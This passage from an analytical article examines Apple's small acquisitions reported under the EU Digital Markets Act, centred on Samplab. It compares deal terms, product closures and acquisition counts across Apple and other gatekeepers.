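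A more general limit of the reply is that it gives a good reason to let founders sell, but not to let the buyer close the product. Apple could have paid the same price and kept the service running for another year, although it would have had to pay for servers and support. The prospect of a sale can also influence what founders build, since someone who hopes to sell to Apple has more reason to make a feature Apple lacks than a program that competes with Logic Pro.

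## How the deal compares with Apple's other reported acquisitions

Between October 2025 and June 2026, Apple reported deals with at least ten companies, including Samplab. Most made specialised software, several had only one or a few employees, and at least five of their products have shut down or are shutting down. Samplab was therefore an ordinary purchase for Apple. But Apple bought some of Samplab's assets outright, whereas in two other AI deals reported that June, it mainly licensed the technology.

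### Apple's entries since 2025

Most of the details below come from *Apple Acquisition*, MacRumors' index of its articles on the subject. The details for the autumn 2026 entries come from Rechsteiner, from MacTechNews' *Apple übernimmt nächstes KI-Startup* and from Evans's *Apple acquires Sean Knapp’s Ascend.io* (2026).

The first three companies appear in an annex to Carugati's submission, published by his consultancy, Digital Competition (2025). The annex gives only the names of the companies on the Commission's list by July 2025. Because of the four-month wait, Apple must have reported those deals by the end of March.

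Quotation marks show an entry's own words, and a dash means that this coverage does not give the detail.

| Company | What it made | Form of the deal | Reported | Published | What happened to the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueMeeting | Realistic avatars for video calls | – | Early 2025 | By July 2025 | – |
| WhyLabs | Tools for monitoring AI models | – | Early 2025 | By July 2025 | – |
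| Pointable | AI software | – | Early 2025 | By July 2025 | – |
| Kuzu | A graph database | – | October 2025 | By 11 February 2026 | Website offline, code archived |
| invrs.io | Tools for photonics research | Certain assets, and the only employee | October 2025 | Late February 2026 | – |
| Color.io (Patchflyer) | A web tool for colour grading | Purchase of the company, and a job for its owner | January 2026 | By 11 May 2026 | Closed before the deal became public |
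| Animato | Avatars for video chats and tutoring | A licence, and hiring | January 2026 | By 19 May 2026 | – |
| Play (Rabbit 3 Times) | An app design tool | Certain assets, and the right to hire certain employees | February 2026 | Late June 2026 | Apparently closed |
| SigScalr | Software for analysing logs | Certain assets, and hiring | March 2026 | 13 July 2026 | – |
| PlasmaSolve | Simulation software for manufacturers | "the entire issued share capital", and hiring | By early April 2026 | 3 August 2026 | Website still active in August |
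| Huxe | An app for personalised audio briefings | A non-exclusive licence, and job offers | June 2026 | By 9 October 2026 | Closed on 28 May |
| Samplab | A note editor | "certain assets", and job offers | 17 June 2026 | 19 October 2026 | Closed on 17 September |
| Ascend.io (Ascension Labs) | Software for managing company data | "a non-exclusive license", "certain patents", and job offers | 30 June 2026 | 30 October 2026 | Winding down |

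The Kuzu row is the least certain. MacRumors credits AppleInsider with spotting the deal and says Apple completed it in October 2025. The news came out about four months later, in February 2026, so AppleInsider most likely found the deal on the Commission's list, and October is probably when Apple reported it.

The Ascend.io date seems to have caused the same confusion. Bergmann (2026), in *Datenanalyse*, credits AppleInsider with the claim that the deal was settled by 30 June. The entry appeared on 30 October, exactly four months later, so 30 June is almost certainly the day Apple reported the deal, which it may have completed later. Ascend.io appears to be the newest Apple entry the press has covered, with no sign of another in November or early December 2026.

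### How much of each company Apple took

Apple hired people in every deal since October 2025 whose terms are public. What it acquired besides staff ranged from a whole company to permission to use a company's technology.

PlasmaSolve is the clearest case of Apple buying a whole company. The Czech firm was founded in 2016. Its main product, MatSight, simulates how manufacturers deposit thin layers of metal from vapour. Apple has long used coatings of this kind to protect iPhone casings from scratches.

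MacRumors' *Apple Acquiring Materials Science Company PlasmaSolve* quotes the entry, under which an Apple subsidiary would buy all of the company's shares, but the article opens by describing a purchase of "certain assets". MacRumors probably reused the sentence from its SigScalr article three weeks earlier, which opened almost identically. Someone who read only that sentence would have thought that PlasmaSolve's owners kept the company.

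The terms in the other rows, for invrs.io, Play and SigScalr, come from summaries of the same kind, so they could contain the same mistake. The evidence for Samplab is better because journalists quoted the entry itself, and the company continued under its founders with a new name.

The PlasmaSolve entry is also relevant to whether Apple mainly wanted Samplab's staff. Apple would "offer employment to and hire certain PlasmaSolve employees", the same wording as in the Samplab entry except for the company name. A buyer of all a company's shares does not normally need to offer its employees jobs, because they still work for the same company. Apple may have wanted to move some of them to another part of its business. But if Apple uses this phrase even when it buys a whole company, the phrase is probably standard, and finding it in the Samplab entry is very weak evidence for an acqui-hire.

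Anyone could already use invrs.io's tools, so most of what Apple gained must have been the staff. Using his LinkedIn profile, MacRumors identified Martin Schubert, who founded the company in 2023, as its only employee.

Huxe is the most useful comparison for Samplab, because Apple reported both deals in June 2026 and both companies used AI to work with audio. Huxe's three founders had worked on NotebookLM, Google's AI research tool. *Apple acqui-hires AI startup founded by former NotebookLM developers* (Mendes, 2026) describes how the Huxe app turned a user's email and calendar into a daily briefing and generated podcast-style conversations on chosen subjects. Apple only made job offers and took a non-exclusive licence to Huxe's technology.

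Terms like these would have been enough if Apple had wanted only Samplab's founders. A licence could have let Fritsche and Hutter reuse their old code at Apple without infringing their former company's rights. Apple instead bought assets, apparently including the name and web address, which suggests that it valued Samplab's technology more than Huxe's.

This difference may not mean much. Fritsche and Hutter owned all of Samplab, so they could sell its assets without asking other shareholders, and they had little reason to keep the code of a product they were closing. Apple also bought assets from invrs.io, although it can hardly have needed them.

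In the Ascend.io deal, Apple would receive a non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property and "be assigned certain patents owned by Ascend", according to the entry that Evans quotes. A licence lets Apple use an invention, but only the patent's owner can stop competitors from using it. The deal shows that Apple can choose which parts of a company's technology to own and which to license. Its purchase of "certain assets" from Samplab could reflect a similar choice.

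Deals built around a non-exclusive licence may not be concentrations, but gatekeepers sometimes report borderline deals as a precaution. The European Commission encourages this and has received several such reports, some about acqui-hires. It does not name the companies, so it is unclear whether Apple's licence deals are among them.

### What happened to the products

For customers, the Color.io deal most closely resembles Samplab's, because both products closed before users could learn of Apple's involvement. Jonathan Ochmann ran Color.io alone through his company, Patchflyer, and photographers and filmmakers used it to adjust the colours of their pictures and footage. It had more than 200,000 users. Ochmann announced in 2025 that it would close. Apple reported the deal in January 2026, and the press found the entry in May.

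The timing makes it hard to tell how far Apple caused these closures. Huxe announced in May that it was ending its app and shut it down on 28 May, according to Rechsteiner. Its EU entry was public by 9 October, so with a four-month wait before publication, Apple had reported the deal by 9 June. If MacTechNews is right that the deal dates from June, Apple reported it within twelve days of the closure. Apple and Huxe could have agreed on the deal before Huxe told its users, or Huxe could have given up on the app and then looked for a buyer.

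Samplab is a clearer case because it announced its closure after 17 June, when Apple had already reported the deal. Samplab's founders therefore knew about the sale when they announced the closure, which is not certain for Huxe or Color.io.

Ascend.io spent about ten years developing software that collects and prepares large amounts of company data, and had recently added AI agents to do routine parts of this work. The company now says on its website that it is "winding down operations". Businesses that built their data systems around its software may have to move them elsewhere, which usually takes more work than replacing a music plugin.

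Open-source products are harder to withdraw. SigScalr's main product, SigLens, was open source, so people who have the published code can keep using it under its licence. Kuzu's code is archived on GitHub, which normally means that anyone can still read and copy it but its developers no longer update it. Samplab's customers could not keep using its note editor, because it depended on the company's servers.

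Apple keeps some of the products it buys running. Digital Competition's annex includes the Pixelmator Team, whose image editor Apple still sells as Pixelmator Pro. Apple has also not closed MotionVFX, which made popular plugins for Final Cut Pro. In 2018, before the DMA, Apple bought Buddybuild, a Canadian service for app developers, and supported it until March 2021, according to MacRumors.

Like Samplab, Pixelmator and MotionVFX made creative software for the Mac, which strengthens the case that Apple will use Samplab's technology in Logic Pro. But Apple kept selling Pixelmator Pro and added MotionVFX's work to an existing program within months of buying the company, while Samplab's editor has disappeared with no sign yet of a successor. So far, Samplab looks more like Color.io, whose technology Apple has not visibly used either.

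### Q.ai and the price of the small deals

On 29 January 2026, Apple confirmed to Reuters that it had bought the Israeli audio startup Q.ai. Sources cited by the Financial Times put the price at close to $2 billion. According to MacRumors, that would make Q.ai Apple's second-biggest acquisition, after the headphone company Beats, which cost $3 billion in 2014.

| | Q.ai | Samplab |
|---|---|---|
| How the public learned of it | Apple confirmed it to a news agency | An entry on the Commission's list |
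| Price | Reportedly close to $2 billion | Not public |
| What Apple bought | The company | Certain assets |

Counting entries is a poor way to judge where Apple spends its money, as the Q.ai purchase shows. Prices for the ten deals since October 2025 are not public, but among older purchases of small companies, Apple reportedly paid several tens of millions of dollars for Camerai, an Israeli photography startup, and about $100 million for Mobeewave, which let phones accept card payments. Even if Apple had paid $100 million for each of the ten, the total would be $1 billion, half of what it reportedly paid for Q.ai. The real total could be far lower, since some of the ten companies had only one employee.

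Q.ai and Samplab share an interest in audio, but nothing public connects Samplab's note editor to Q.ai's work. They may belong to separate projects, and Apple could have made either deal without the other.

### What the pattern supports

Bergmann says Apple is on a shopping spree to make up for its weak position in AI, after a disappointing start for Apple Intelligence. The deals on the list only partly support this. By 9 October 2026, the press had reported eight Apple deals disclosed since the start of the year, if Kuzu belongs on the list, and Mendes counted Huxe as at least the fourth related to AI. Samplab and Ascend.io bring the total to ten, at least six of them related to AI. AI is the most common subject, but the list also includes deals involving coatings and app design.

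None of these companies appears to have trained a general-purpose AI model that could compete with the largest ones. They made tools for narrow tasks:

- **Creative work:** Color.io, Play and Samplab.
- **Data and software systems:** Kuzu, SigScalr and Ascend.io.
- **Physical products:** PlasmaSolve and invrs.io.
- **Avatars and personal audio:** Animato and Huxe.

Apple could use Ascend.io's data tools entirely inside the company. AppleInsider's *AI data handling firm Ascend.io acquired by Apple* (2026) points out that the software manages company data and is not a consumer product. If Apple's engineers adopted it, customers would probably never notice, so the lack of a new feature is no evidence that Apple wasted its money. If Apple never released a note editor after buying Samplab's assets, that would be stronger evidence of waste, because such a tool is useful mainly to musicians.

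There is good evidence that Apple repeatedly buys small teams with a specialised skill and takes only the parts of their companies it wants, but weaker evidence that this is its whole approach to AI. The list leaves out what Apple develops itself and technology it uses under ordinary commercial contracts. For instance, the assistant in Logic Pro uses OpenAI's models, but a contract to use them would not appear on the list because it would not be a change of control. Even a large purchase can fall outside Article 14 if the target offers no digital service and doesn't enable the collection of data.

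The list also cannot show whether the DMA changed Apple's behaviour, because it has no entries from before September 2023, when the European Commission first designated Apple. Older news reports suggest that Apple followed the same pattern well before the DMA. The research firm GlobalData found that Apple bought more AI companies between 2016 and 2020 than Google, Microsoft, Facebook or Accenture. The websites of several of its purchases from those years, including the podcast app Scout FM and the AI startup Vilynx, also went offline.

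The way the public learns of Apple's acquisitions has changed. MacRumors learned of the Camerai purchase from an Israeli newspaper about a year and a half after the deal, and of several others from Bloomberg. Some small purchases from that period may never have become public. More Apple deals are visible now, but that alone does not mean Apple makes more of them.

The pace seems to have risen within the DMA period. Apple had ten deals on the list by July 2025 and must have reported them all in the roughly 19 months from September 2023 to March 2025. It reported ten in the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026, about twice the earlier rate. This comparison leaves out anything Apple reported between April and September 2025, and part of the increase could come from more cautious reporting.

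### Other gatekeepers

Digital Competition's annex allows a comparison of Apple with the other gatekeepers up to July 2025. It lists 28 deals, although the total in the document's text is 25.

| Gatekeeper | Deals | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 10 | Pixelmator Team, DarwinAI, WhyLabs |
| Alphabet | 9 | Galileo AI, Cameyo, HTC |
| Microsoft | 4 | Activision Blizzard, Inflection |
| Amazon | 3 | Perceive, MX Media |
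| ByteDance | 2 | Tokopedia, IO Media |
| Meta | 0 | |
| Booking | 0 | |

Apple had the most entries, but only one more than Alphabet. That gap is too small to show that Apple is unusually keen on acquisitions, especially since it could come from a single doubtful deal that one company would report and another would not.

The other gatekeepers' deals vary more in size. Microsoft's include Activision Blizzard, one of the world's largest games companies, and ByteDance's include Tokopedia, a major Indonesian shopping platform. None of Apple's ten deals is close to either in size. However, a deal listed under a company's name may cover only part of that company. Alphabet did not buy all of HTC, the Taiwanese electronics company, just as Apple did not buy all of Samplab.

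Other gatekeepers also make small AI purchases. Four of Alphabet's nine targets have "AI" in their names, and the European Commission found that the vast majority of the acquisitions gatekeepers reported in 2025 focused on AI. Apple's purchases from this period include DarwinAI, which had worked on making AI systems smaller and more efficient. That work suits Apple because it runs many AI features on customers' devices.

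The zeros for Meta and Booking are weak evidence that they made no deals. Booking became a gatekeeper only in May 2024, eight months after the first six, so it had less time to report any. Neither figure would include minority investments or deals still within the four-month wait.
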